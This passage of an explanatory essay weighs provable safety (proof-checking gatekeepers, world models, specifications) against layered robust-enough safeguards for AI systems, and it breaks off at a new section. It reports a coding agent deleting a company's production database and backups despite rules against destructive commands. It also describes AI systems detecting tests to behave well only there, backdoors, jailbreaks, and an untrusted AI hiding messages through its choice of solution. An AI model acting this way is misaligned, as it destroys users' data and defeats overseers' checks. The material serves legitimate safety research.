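# Provable safety versus robust-enough safety in AI systems

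## What the dispute is about

Provable safety and robust-enough safety are standards that researchers have proposed for deciding when to let a powerful AI system act. Under the provable standard, a system may act only if there is a mathematical proof that it meets a stated safety requirement. Under the robust-enough standard, operators rely on several safeguards, each of which sometimes fails, and accept the system if the safeguards together keep harm below an agreed level. Supporters of robust-enough safety often point to human organisations, where courts, audits and inspections are useful even though nobody has proved anything about the people involved.

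In April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using an AI agent that met neither standard. An agent is a model that can run commands and use online services as well as produce text. This one was Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it had access to the company's live servers. On 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026), the agent deleted the production database and the backups in nine seconds with one call to the cloud provider, Railway. Skye Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent found mismatched login credentials, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and acted as if the deletion could affect only the staging environment, the copy of the system developers use for testing. Its access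 token worked across environments, Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Only a three-month-old backup survived. Both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive commands. "Both safeguards failed simultaneously," the founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post quoted in HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*.

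Before switching such an agent on, a strict advocate of proof would want a precise statement of what must never happen, such as a command destroying production data or its last backup without a named person's approval. She would also want a mathematical description of what each Railway command does to each volume, and a gatekeeper, a small trusted program that lets a command through only after checking a proof that the command is safe. An advocate of robust-enough safety would want a token that works only in staging, a confirmation step for deletions, a monitor on the agent's commands and a backup stored elsewhere, along with evidence of how often each of these fails. PocketOS had no proofs, and its ordinary safeguards amounted to little more than the written rules.

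A proof might not have saved the database either. The command that destroyed it relied on a wrong assumption about how Railway volumes work. Engineers who shared that assumption would have included it in their mathematical description of the system, and the command would have come with a valid proof that it was harmless.

### Proofs and what they depend on

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the model allows. For example, someone testing a function that returns the larger of two numbers might try 3 and 7, then −1 and 0, and gain some confidence that it works, whereas a proof would cover every pair.

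The precise requirement is called the specification, and it is easy to get wrong. For a function meant to return the larger of two numbers, it is not enough to require that the result be at least as large as both inputs, because a function that always returned the largest number the computer can store would satisfy that. The specification must also require that the result equal one of the inputs. Researchers call the difference between the written requirement and what people meant or needed the specification gap. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is the best-known case for the provable standard. It notes that one can easily write a formal specification under which nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. That specification would still let in a thief with a stolen password, because the password is valid.

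A proof about an AI system's effects on the world needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. For a self-driving car, this would include braking distances on wet and dry roads and the ways a pedestrian might move. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. That isn't enough to prove that a piece of medical advice is harmless, because harm depends on what happens to the patient.

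Nobody can describe pedestrians exactly. Nora Ammann, a co-author of that paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that nobody has to, because an inexact model can be useful as long as it is sound. A model is sound if everything it states is true. Completeness is much more demanding, since it requires everything true to follow from the model. Her example is a model that puts a machine's temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact value. This is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it may allow outcomes that can't happen but never leaves out one that can. If the machine in fact stays between 20 and 30 degrees, the model can be used to prove that it never reaches 60, but not that it never reaches 40, although both are true. Looser models prove less, and a model in which anything can happen is sound but proves nothing of interest. In the comments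 on Ammann's post, one critic called it "risible" to claim that sound models tight enough to be useful are feasible, and another asked how anyone would construct one of human psychology.

Both camps use the term "safety case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for the PocketOS agent might have been that the agent cannot permanently destroy customer data, because its token does not reach production and a separate backup restores everything within an hour, with logs of the restoration tests as evidence. A safety case can include a proof but does not need one.

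### Between a test and a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible kinds of assurance from 0 to 10 by what the verifier (the part of the scheme that checks the system) provides.

| Level | What the verifier delivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Test results, from ad hoc trials through standard test sets to templates that a program fills in at random |
| 4–5 | Results of "fuzzing", in which a program keeps altering the inputs to make the system fail; at level 5 it also watches the system's internal states |
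| 6–7 | An estimate that would become correct if the computation ran for ever; level 7 adds a directed search for likely trouble spots |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains unchecked after a finite run |
| 9 | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Testing can also yield a numerical estimate of risk. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without one, and it takes some three million failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. The estimate also assumes that future driving conditions will resemble those in the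 test. If human drivers grow more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, the estimate no longer holds.

Proofs also differ in strength, which Ammann illustrates with imaginary machines. Engineers might prove a yes-or-no claim, such as that subsystems A and B never operate at the same time. They might prove that subsystem C has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 15°C while it runs. Or they might prove only that a computation would arrive at a correct bound if it ran long enough, and report its current bound of 1 per cent. That bound could be wrong, because the computation may not yet have covered some rare way of failing.

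Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, yet their formal definition of a "guaranteed safe" system also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit. The British government's research agency ARIA, which funded a similar programme under Dalrymple, also admitted such guarantees when *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) widened the programme's scope from sound bounds to levels 7 to 9. According to the updated *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. ARIA's programme page now describes a sharper focus on mathematical tools and cybersecurity. Ammann therefore rejects the choice between complete certainty and mere estimates as a false dichotomy, and on the evidence of these documents she is right, because most proponents of provable safety do not insist on proof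 or nothing.

### What a proof is relative to

Every level on the scale, including the top one, concerns the system as somebody has modelled it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much confidence a proof about such a model justifies. If engineers have proved that a system stays safe for *n* steps according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, they should believe that the system stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that is 99.9 per cent if *ε* is one in a million but about 37 per cent if *ε* is one in a thousand, even though the proof is equally valid in both cases. The formula gives a lower bound because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. The value of *ε* has to come from observation and judgement, since the proof does not supply it.

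The critics base their case on this model gap, the difference between the world model and the real world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), one of the fullest critiques, uses the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. In a passage that Ammann quotes, Dickson observes that the guarantee covered the internal correctness of the onboard software but not the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues more generally in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches the world well enough.

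Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This reply is fair but incomplete. Engineers can inspect an explicit assumption and, as Ammann proposes, monitor whether it still holds and switch to a more cautious backup controller if it doesn't. But confidence in the assumption is still empirical, and the monitor and backup can also fail. In practice, a "provably safe" system would combine a theorem with layered defences, and the serious disagreement is over how much of the system's safety the theorem can establish.

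### Who holds what

Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to accepting nothing less than proof. They describe it as the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that he means harm being impossible under the laws of physics, a stricter standard than persuading a judge. They argue that because a computer has finitely many states, any safety property of it either has a proof or can fail in some way, and a capable enough hostile system may find the failure. This is correct, but a proof can exist without anyone having discovered it, so a system can be safe without a known proof. Tegmark and Omohundro concede this, but reply that people would then have to decide without a guarantee, on evidence that an adversary could manipulate. Omohundro goes further in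 his comment on Ammann's post, writing that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe. That is plausible given how often people find security holes in ordinary software, but it is a generalisation from experience rather than a theorem.

Dalrymple and his sixteen co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, want developers to provide a quantitative safety guarantee for AI systems above some threshold of risk or capability. The guarantee can be a full proof but does not have to be, and they argue that tests alone cannot provide it.

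On the other side, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, wants AI systems to comply with detailed specifications in a way that reasonable people would recognise, much as institutions run on rules and courts. He measures reliability in "nines". Commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, so 99.99999 per cent of flights, or seven nines, end without one. He wants high-stakes uses of AI to have as many nines as the stakes require, and says nobody knows how to achieve this today. Sam Bowman (2025), in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, proposes using many largely independent methods to catch a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from what its developers intended) and then retraining it. He accepts that this means largely giving up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety.

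### How safe, and how dangerous

People in this dispute often conflate the question of how high the standard of assurance should be with the question of how dangerous advanced AI is if nobody takes special care. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. Aviation regulators, for example, certify aircraft to a very strict standard even though none of them expects an airliner to deliberately harm its passengers.

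The reverse combination also exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. But on the book's website, their answer to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* begins with "No." They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because anyone who offers one might be wrong about how the real world works.

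Their example is the rowhammer attack on computer memory. Suppose an engineer proves, from the circuit diagram and the theoretical behaviour of transistors, that a certain program cannot change memory cell 2. The program never writes to cell 2, but it rapidly and repeatedly changes cells 1 and 3 on either side, and the electromagnetic disturbance alters cell 2. The proof has no mathematical error, but the engineer's model left out something that can happen, so it was never a sound overapproximation of the chip. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware, and they look to proofs that extend down to the physics of the device. Such proofs would help against rowhammer now that people know about it, but they would help against a disturbance nobody has thought of only if the model happens to leave enough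 margin.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that they approve of society taking justified risks, and that they are not objecting to a small risk that is hard to rule out. They compare the situation to a car careening toward a cliff, where nobody would be discussing faulty seatbelts. They agree that provable safety is unattainable, so showing this does not refute their position. Evidence that AI systems built with current methods do not go badly wrong by default would count against it. Barak and Bowman directly disagree with them about whether such systems do. Barak thinks humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence as long as the AI working for defenders outweighs the AI working for attackers. Bowman expects alignment to be tractable, though not trivial, for early AGI. He writes that his plan is separate from any claim about how much confidence a developer should require, and he defends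 it as the easier route to whatever level of confidence is within reach in the near future.

The answer to the question about danger affects what counts as evidence. A million miles without incident are informative about a car because the car is not trying to pass a test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that tests cannot easily rule out that an AI system detects the test environment and behaves well only there. Anyone who thinks such systems are likely will heavily discount good test results and find proof attractive despite large drawbacks, while someone who thinks they are rare can treat accumulating good results as evidence of safety. Bowman limits his own claim on this ground, since he expects the key assumptions behind his plan to start failing once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning.

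## How a provably safe AI system is supposed to work

The case for proof starts from hidden weaknesses in AI systems and the attackers who look for them. Tests can miss these weaknesses, and they provide little evidence about a system that is trying to pass them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone can even plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, so that finding it without the trigger is as hard as breaking a code.

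### The argument from a capable adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro assume that every AGI will probably be able to break into computers as well as the best human hackers, and that some AGIs will be hostile or work for hostile people. An attacker needs only one security hole, so a defender has to close them all.

Their claim that every safety property of a computer either has a proof or can fail rests on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his better-known incompleteness theorem). Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow some situation in which it fails. When the axioms fully describe a computer program, that situation is a real sequence of events that a hostile AGI could bring about.

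The theorem provides no method for finding a proof and no estimate of its length. In principle, a property of a finite machine could be proved by checking every state, but a device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The theorem is also less helpful outside software. Omohundro writes that it guarantees a formal proof of any safety property that actually holds for a system, but this is true only if the axioms determine how the system behaves. With a looser model, such as Ammann's for the temperature of a machine, some true safety properties have no proof. The lack of a proof may therefore mean that the machine is dangerous, or only that the model is too loose.

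The argument also relies on the fact that intelligence doesn't help anyone do the impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGIs to persuade, bribe and blackmail people, so they don't want a few officials to be the only protection for nuclear weapons or biohazard laboratories. These methods don't work on a program that checks proofs. A false theorem has no valid proof, so even a superintelligence can't produce one.

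The argument also depends on proofs taking little computation to check. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding the right one may take an enormous search. Checking it only requires confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

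Breaking a proof into parts makes it much easier to find. If a proof takes 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search has about a trillion combinations to try. Splitting it into two halves of 20 choices each reduces that to about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that language models will be good at suggesting such splits.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people can use the work of an AI system they don't trust. The AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The program may run only if a small checker, which the AI had no part in writing, verifies the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want such checks built into hardware throughout the economy. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each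 be built not to work without a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that most of the powerful AI systems people deploy under this scheme will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would then turn these into ordinary code with proofs. They admit that a system may need to be an AGI before it can write out everything it has learned as code, and some researchers would consider that too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's network and extract the algorithms.

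### Whether anything less than proof is worth having

Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that only proof guarantees control of AGI. Even if they are right, other measures may be worth having. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Layered safeguards would cut this to 1 per cent. A proof would cut it to zero, but there is only a one-in-five chance of finishing it in time. Pursuing only the proof leaves a risk of 8 per cent, using only the safeguards leaves 1 per cent, and doing both leaves 0.8 per cent.

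If the adversary finds every hole, however, imperfect safeguards leave the risk at 10 per cent and only the proof reduces it. So whether "only proof guarantees safety" implies "only proof is worth having" depends on how thorough the adversary is, which is an empirical question. An attacker who can study a stolen copy of a system for months may well find every hole, while an AI agent that gets a few attempts, under observation and with limited computing power, may miss some.

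Tegmark and Omohundro don't take this step consistently. They call today's alignment training valuable, though inadequate. They also want security chips to erase their keys when they detect tampering, because an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. And they compare their proposed rules for AI with drug approval, where a company must "prove" to a regulator such as the American FDA that its product meets safety standards. Drug companies do this with clinical trials, which provide statistical evidence from a sample of patients, so drug approval is an example of the robust-enough standard.

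Dalrymple and colleagues make a better comparison, with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for calculating whether something is safe instead of only trying it out. It doesn't show that the calculation has to be a proof, since bridge engineers also rely on safety margins, load tests and inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a safety case to use empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both.

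### The three parts of the design

The design that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI" has a world model, a specification and a verifier. The AI system that proposes actions can remain a black box. In the version with a gatekeeper, the system has to submit a proof with each proposed action.

The world model has to cover every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification, and where feasible it should be a sound overapproximation. It must also handle two kinds of uncertainty. Sometimes engineers know the odds, for example that a pump fails on one day in a thousand. At other times they know only the range of possibilities, for example that between 0 and 4 units of water flow into a tank each minute, but not how likely each value is. Economists call this second kind Knightian uncertainty. A proof that covers it has to hold for every value in the range.

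A specification such as "never harm a human" needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Theorists have proposed some, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither concept is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once where nobody is confident in any single one, and they think collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk. ARIA's more practical version sets an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Without that comparison, a system that manages a hospital's beds would violate its specification whenever a patient died, even if nobody could have saved the patient.

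The 0-to-10 scale in the previous section applies only to the verifier, but engineers can also build the world model and the specification with more or less rigour.

Even a correct proof leaves an untrusted AI one way to cause trouble, which is to send a hidden message through its choice of solution. If 1,024 solutions would pass the check, the AI can send an accomplice 10 bits of information by choosing a particular one. Ammann proposes requiring a further proof that the solution is the only one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Because many tasks have more than one good solution, she also suggests a weaker requirement that limits how much information the choice can carry.

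### A worked example with a backup controller

Proving that an advanced AI system will behave safely forever is usually hopeless. Ammann describes a less demanding arrangement, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs the advanced controller with a simple, trusted backup. At every step, a gatekeeper checks that the backup could still take over and bring the system to safety, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe.

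Imagine a tank that holds 100 units of water, with an AI system in charge of the inlet valve. According to the engineers' world model, at most 4 units flow in per step, whatever the AI does with the valve. The specification says that the level must never exceed 100. The backup controller can shut the valve, but this takes 2 steps, and water keeps flowing in meanwhile. The gatekeeper therefore lets the AI control the valve for one more step only if

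current level + 4 + (2 × 4) ≤ 100.

At level 88 the sum is 88 + 4 + 8 = 100, so the AI may continue. At level 90 the sum would be 102, so the gatekeeper blocks the AI and the backup takes over at once, which keeps the level at or below 98.

This rule checks only three steps ahead, but it protects the tank for as long as the AI runs. The backup can prevent an overflow from any level up to 92. The AI may act only at 88 or below, so its step can't take the level past 92. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The proof assumes that the AI can't tamper with the backup, the valve or the level sensor, but it assumes nothing about the AI's intentions or intelligence.

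Now suppose the real inflow is 5. At level 88 the proof still passes the check, because it assumes an inflow of at most 4. The level rises to 93 during the AI's step, then to 98 and 103 while the backup closes the valve, and the tank overflows. The mathematics is correct, so the overflow is due entirely to the model gap.

The runtime monitor that Ammann recommends would detect a rise of 5 in one step, but the level would already be 93, too high for the backup to prevent an overflow. If the inflow had first reached 5 when the level was 80, the monitor would have raised the alarm at 85 and the backup would have stopped the water at 95. Monitoring can make up for a wrong model only if the system can still recover when the error first appears.

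The engineers could also assume a higher inflow from the start. The table shows what this costs.

| Highest inflow in the model | Highest level at which the AI may act | Peak level if it acts there and the real inflow is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88 | 103 (overflow) |
| 5 | 85 | 100 |
| 6 | 82 | 97 |
| 20 | 40 | 55 |
| 34 | None | AI never acts |

A model that allows an inflow of 6 is a sound overapproximation, and the operator loses little by using it. A model that allows 34 is also sound, but under it the gatekeeper would never let the AI act, even with the tank empty. Someone can measure a water tank's inflow for a few years and choose a sensible figure. The dispute over provable safety is largely about how many important systems have a bound that is both safe and useful, as the tank does.

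The tank's specification also has a gap. It doesn't rule out running dry, so a controller that keeps the valve shut forever meets it while the town has no water. Ammann proposes writing the performance goals separately, so that the controller must reach certain states while avoiding others. This helps with omissions that somebody has noticed. She suggests that AI tools could help people find the rest by producing surprising cases that the specification permits.

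Real specifications sometimes guarantee less than they seem to. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules for autonomous cars, requires among other things that a car be able to brake in time to stay 50 centimetres from a pedestrian. But no car can avoid every collision with someone who jumps out from behind a van, so the rules are meant to ensure that the car never *causes* an accident, provided that its sensors work and other people behave as the model assumes. This is a reasonable goal, similar to the standard for human drivers, but a passenger who hears "provably safe" may well think it means no crashes.

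The backup arrangement also needs a safe state to return to. A tank is safe with its valve shut, and a factory robot can usually stop. But an email can't be unsent, and PocketOS had no quick way to undo its agent's deletion. For irreversible actions like these, the gatekeeper has to get the decision right beforehand.

### Proofs about symbols

Dickson's most general objection is that proofs apply to symbols and rules, whereas AI systems act in a physical world for which nobody has a complete set of rules. In his example of the Mars lander, he notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the total risk to software. If formal verification removed all of the software risk, the failure rate would fall from about 50 to about 40 per cent, which would be a valuable improvement but far from a guaranteed landing.

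Ammann replies that a model can leave out most of the physics and still be good enough. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. The robot beat most human players. This shows that a simplified model can be useful, but not that it is sound. Ammann acknowledges that the approximation had no certified limit on its error, and a robot that misjudges the bounce only loses a point. Her stronger answer to Dickson is overapproximation, as with the inflow to the tank.

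Dickson also argues that even if scientists knew all the rules, they would lack the data for a precise model. Predicting what a new virus does to a person, he says, would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

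Ammann instead asks whether a virus can infect people at all, which she says can be settled without predicting the course of an illness. To show that it can't, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Because this test overapproximates the danger, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It would still be far easier than simulating a body, though Ammann accepts that it is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA. Ammann's approach makes the modelling problem much smaller, but someone still has to make sure that the smaller problem includes everything that matters.

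Matching a proof to a machine is also difficult. Dickson asks how someone who buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof of its safety can know that the circuits inside are the ones in the proof. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server can't even open the machine to check. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, but agrees that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. ARIA still lists matching proofs to machines among its open problems.

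### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds, who thinks a world model only moves the problem, turned down an offer to co-author the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

Moving the problem from the AI system to the world model is worthwhile if it makes the problem easier. In the tank example, the operator no longer has to find out whether an AI system is trustworthy, which nobody knows how to do. Instead, she has to find out whether more than 4 units of water can flow in per step, which a plumber can help her check. But if the specification forbids an AI system from manipulating the person it is talking to, the world model has to describe how people respond to words, which is no easier than judging the AI.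 Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore weak for tanks and power grids but strong for conversation.

The sharpest disagreement was over DNA synthesis. Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesis machines that verify that a sequence is safe for humans, and said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant for a biosafety board to draw up a whitelist of permitted sequences, rather than for the machine to test whether a sequence is harmful. The proof would show only that the machine can't make anything not on the list.

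This proposal is much more feasible, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology. It is also narrower than Tegmark and Omohundro's, in which AI design systems would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Under the whitelist, the proof shows only that the machine will synthesise nothing that isn't on the list, and the board decides whether the listed sequences are harmless. The board can make mistakes, and researchers with a new sequence would have to wait for its approval.

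Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can avoid the danger by building only "tool AI", which answers questions and doesn't act. A user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and having it write the answer as commands for a robot. Omohundro takes this as a reason to put gatekeepers on robots and other equipment, so that dangerous commands fail no matter who or what sends them. An AI system could still use equipment that has no gatekeeper.

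Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of the Dalrymple paper, published a list of projects in a post also called *Provably Safe AI*. One project was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds offered to stake up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that this project would fail. Omohundro said that he doesn't bet, but another supporter of the approach agreed to the main terms. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a verified design and made at least three working copies. If the locks exist, his opponent wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have seriously tried and failed to pick one.

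A lock is a good test because it is small, familiar and entirely physical, but someone in the discussion immediately asked what counts as picking it. A special device might open the lock by a mechanical trick no locksmith has thought of, whereas a robot that takes the key from the owner's pocket presumably shouldn't count. The two sides left such questions to an arbitrator, but a formal specification has to settle them in advance.

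### What the supporters give up

Ammann considers guaranteed safe AI best suited to fields that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify formally what a safe answer is. She also excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless there are so many people that their differences average out. For example, a grid operator can work out an upper limit for a city's electricity demand without knowing when any one resident will boil a kettle.

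She also limits the approach to AI systems that are too dangerous to use directly but not capable enough to discover new physics by thought and simulation alone. A more capable system might find a way of acting on the world that no human modeller had included, as happened with rowhammer.

These concessions make Ammann's position much easier to defend than that of Tegmark and Omohundro, who give "never lies" as an example of a requirement that an AGI's owner could impose by proof. A proof that a system never lies would need a formal account of what its sentences mean, what it believes and what its listeners will understand, which is the kind of thing she considers out of reach. Criticism of the stronger claim largely does not apply to hers. But her version does not cover much of what people now use AI for, including conversation, advice and most office work.

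She replies that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection. Verified software in power stations, banks and laboratories would limit the damage any AI system could do, including one that no gatekeeper controls. This plan could plausibly make the world harder to attack, but an AI system could still deceive the people who use it.

### ARIA's attempt to build it

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest test of the gatekeeper idea so far. The original plan was for some teams to build the mathematical tools, others to train AI systems to use them, and others to apply the results to systems such as energy grids and supply chains.

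In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to have a team develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, when ARIA was about to choose the team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that ARIA would probably choose nobody, because general-purpose models would soon have many of the same abilities. When a colleague asked why they didn't just stop, he agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools.

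ARIA later cancelled a planned funding call for applications that control physical equipment. The projects it would have funded were meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of a general chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had turned out to be wrong. Projects already under way were to continue until their scheduled end. In one of them, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

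Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains an adviser. In the new programme thesis she wrote for ARIA in May 2026, Ammann says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers, the original hope, has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. It starts with cybersecurity, where earlier projects have shown that verified software can withstand expert attackers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. In June 2026 ARIA was inviting one group of teams to build and verify security-critical components and another to try to break them. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

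ARIA dropped demonstrating provable safety as its programme's main aim before anyone had built a gatekeeper for an advanced AI system and seen it fail, so the change doesn't show that gatekeepers don't work. Progress in AI had made proofs easier to produce, which helps the technical case, but it had also put powerful models into general use before any gatekeeper was ready. The change still weakens the claim that provable safety is a practical way to control the most powerful AI systems, because ARIA's programme was the best placed to demonstrate it.

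The new thesis also partly overlaps with the critics' views. As AI systems take over producing proofs, ARIA expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and it is funding tools to help people examine both. It plans to include runtime monitoring as an extra layer of defence. It also accepts that how much AI can help people with this work still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

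## What can be proved about a trained neural network

A gatekeeper lets people use a neural network without proving anything about the network itself. Proving the network safe and then letting it act freely would be simpler, but several writers claim that this is mathematically impossible. Most of their arguments derive from a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

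Rice's theorem applies to yes-or-no questions about what a program does, not how long its code is or how it is written. An example is whether a program ever sends a command to delete a database. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program.

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The program would loop forever if the algorithm output "stops" and stop at once if it output "runs forever", so either output would be wrong.

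No safety checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever sends the delete command. Suppose one could. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, we could write a new program that runs P on x with P's commands blocked, and then sends the delete command. The new program sends that command exactly when P stops on x, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A similar construction works for any other property of input-output behavior that some programs have and others lack.

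The theorem only rules out methods that must answer correctly for every program. A checker that may return "don't know" can be right every time it gives an answer. A program with no instructions for sending commands, for example, is easy to prove safe. An engineer who insists on proof can write programs in a style the checker can follow and refuse to run any it can't settle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) draw this conclusion in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They recommend building AI systems from components with a proven property, combined in ways that preserve it, and they see their work as support for Tegmark and Omohundro.

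In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) goes much further and concludes that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for AI that is 100 per cent safe. Yet he accepts that a tic-tac-toe program can be verified completely from its source code. His argument concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Every AI system now in use lies between these two, and Rice's theorem doesn't determine which of these systems can be proved safe.

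### Networks that always stop

A trained neural network is a program that carries out a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations for each input, and then stops. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input has a fixed length of *L* bits, one could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and check every output. This is impossible in practice, since even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits.

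Language models complicate this because they run in a loop. The model produces one word or piece of a word at a time until it produces an end marker. That marker might never come, so developers also cap the length of the output. An agent adds another loop around the first. Melo and colleagues want a counter or similar mechanism that forces the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps. An earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), suggests a limit on the order of 2⁸⁰ steps (about a trillion trillion), with around 32 final states so that specialists can study each one.

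Their title slightly overstates the result, because a guarantee that a system stops is not enough to make its safety decidable. Consider a program that takes a number *n*, runs P on x for *n* steps, and sends the delete command if P has stopped by then. This program stops for every *n*. But it sends the command for some *n* exactly if P eventually stops, so deciding whether it is safe for all *n* would again solve the halting problem. A fixed limit on steps does make safety decidable, because it also limits how much input the system can read and leaves a finite number of cases. As Melo and colleagues say, the limit only makes the safety question answerable, and the answer may still be that the system is unsafe.

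### Truth, complexity and change

Three more recent results claim to find limits on safe AI, each with its own definition of what has to be shown.

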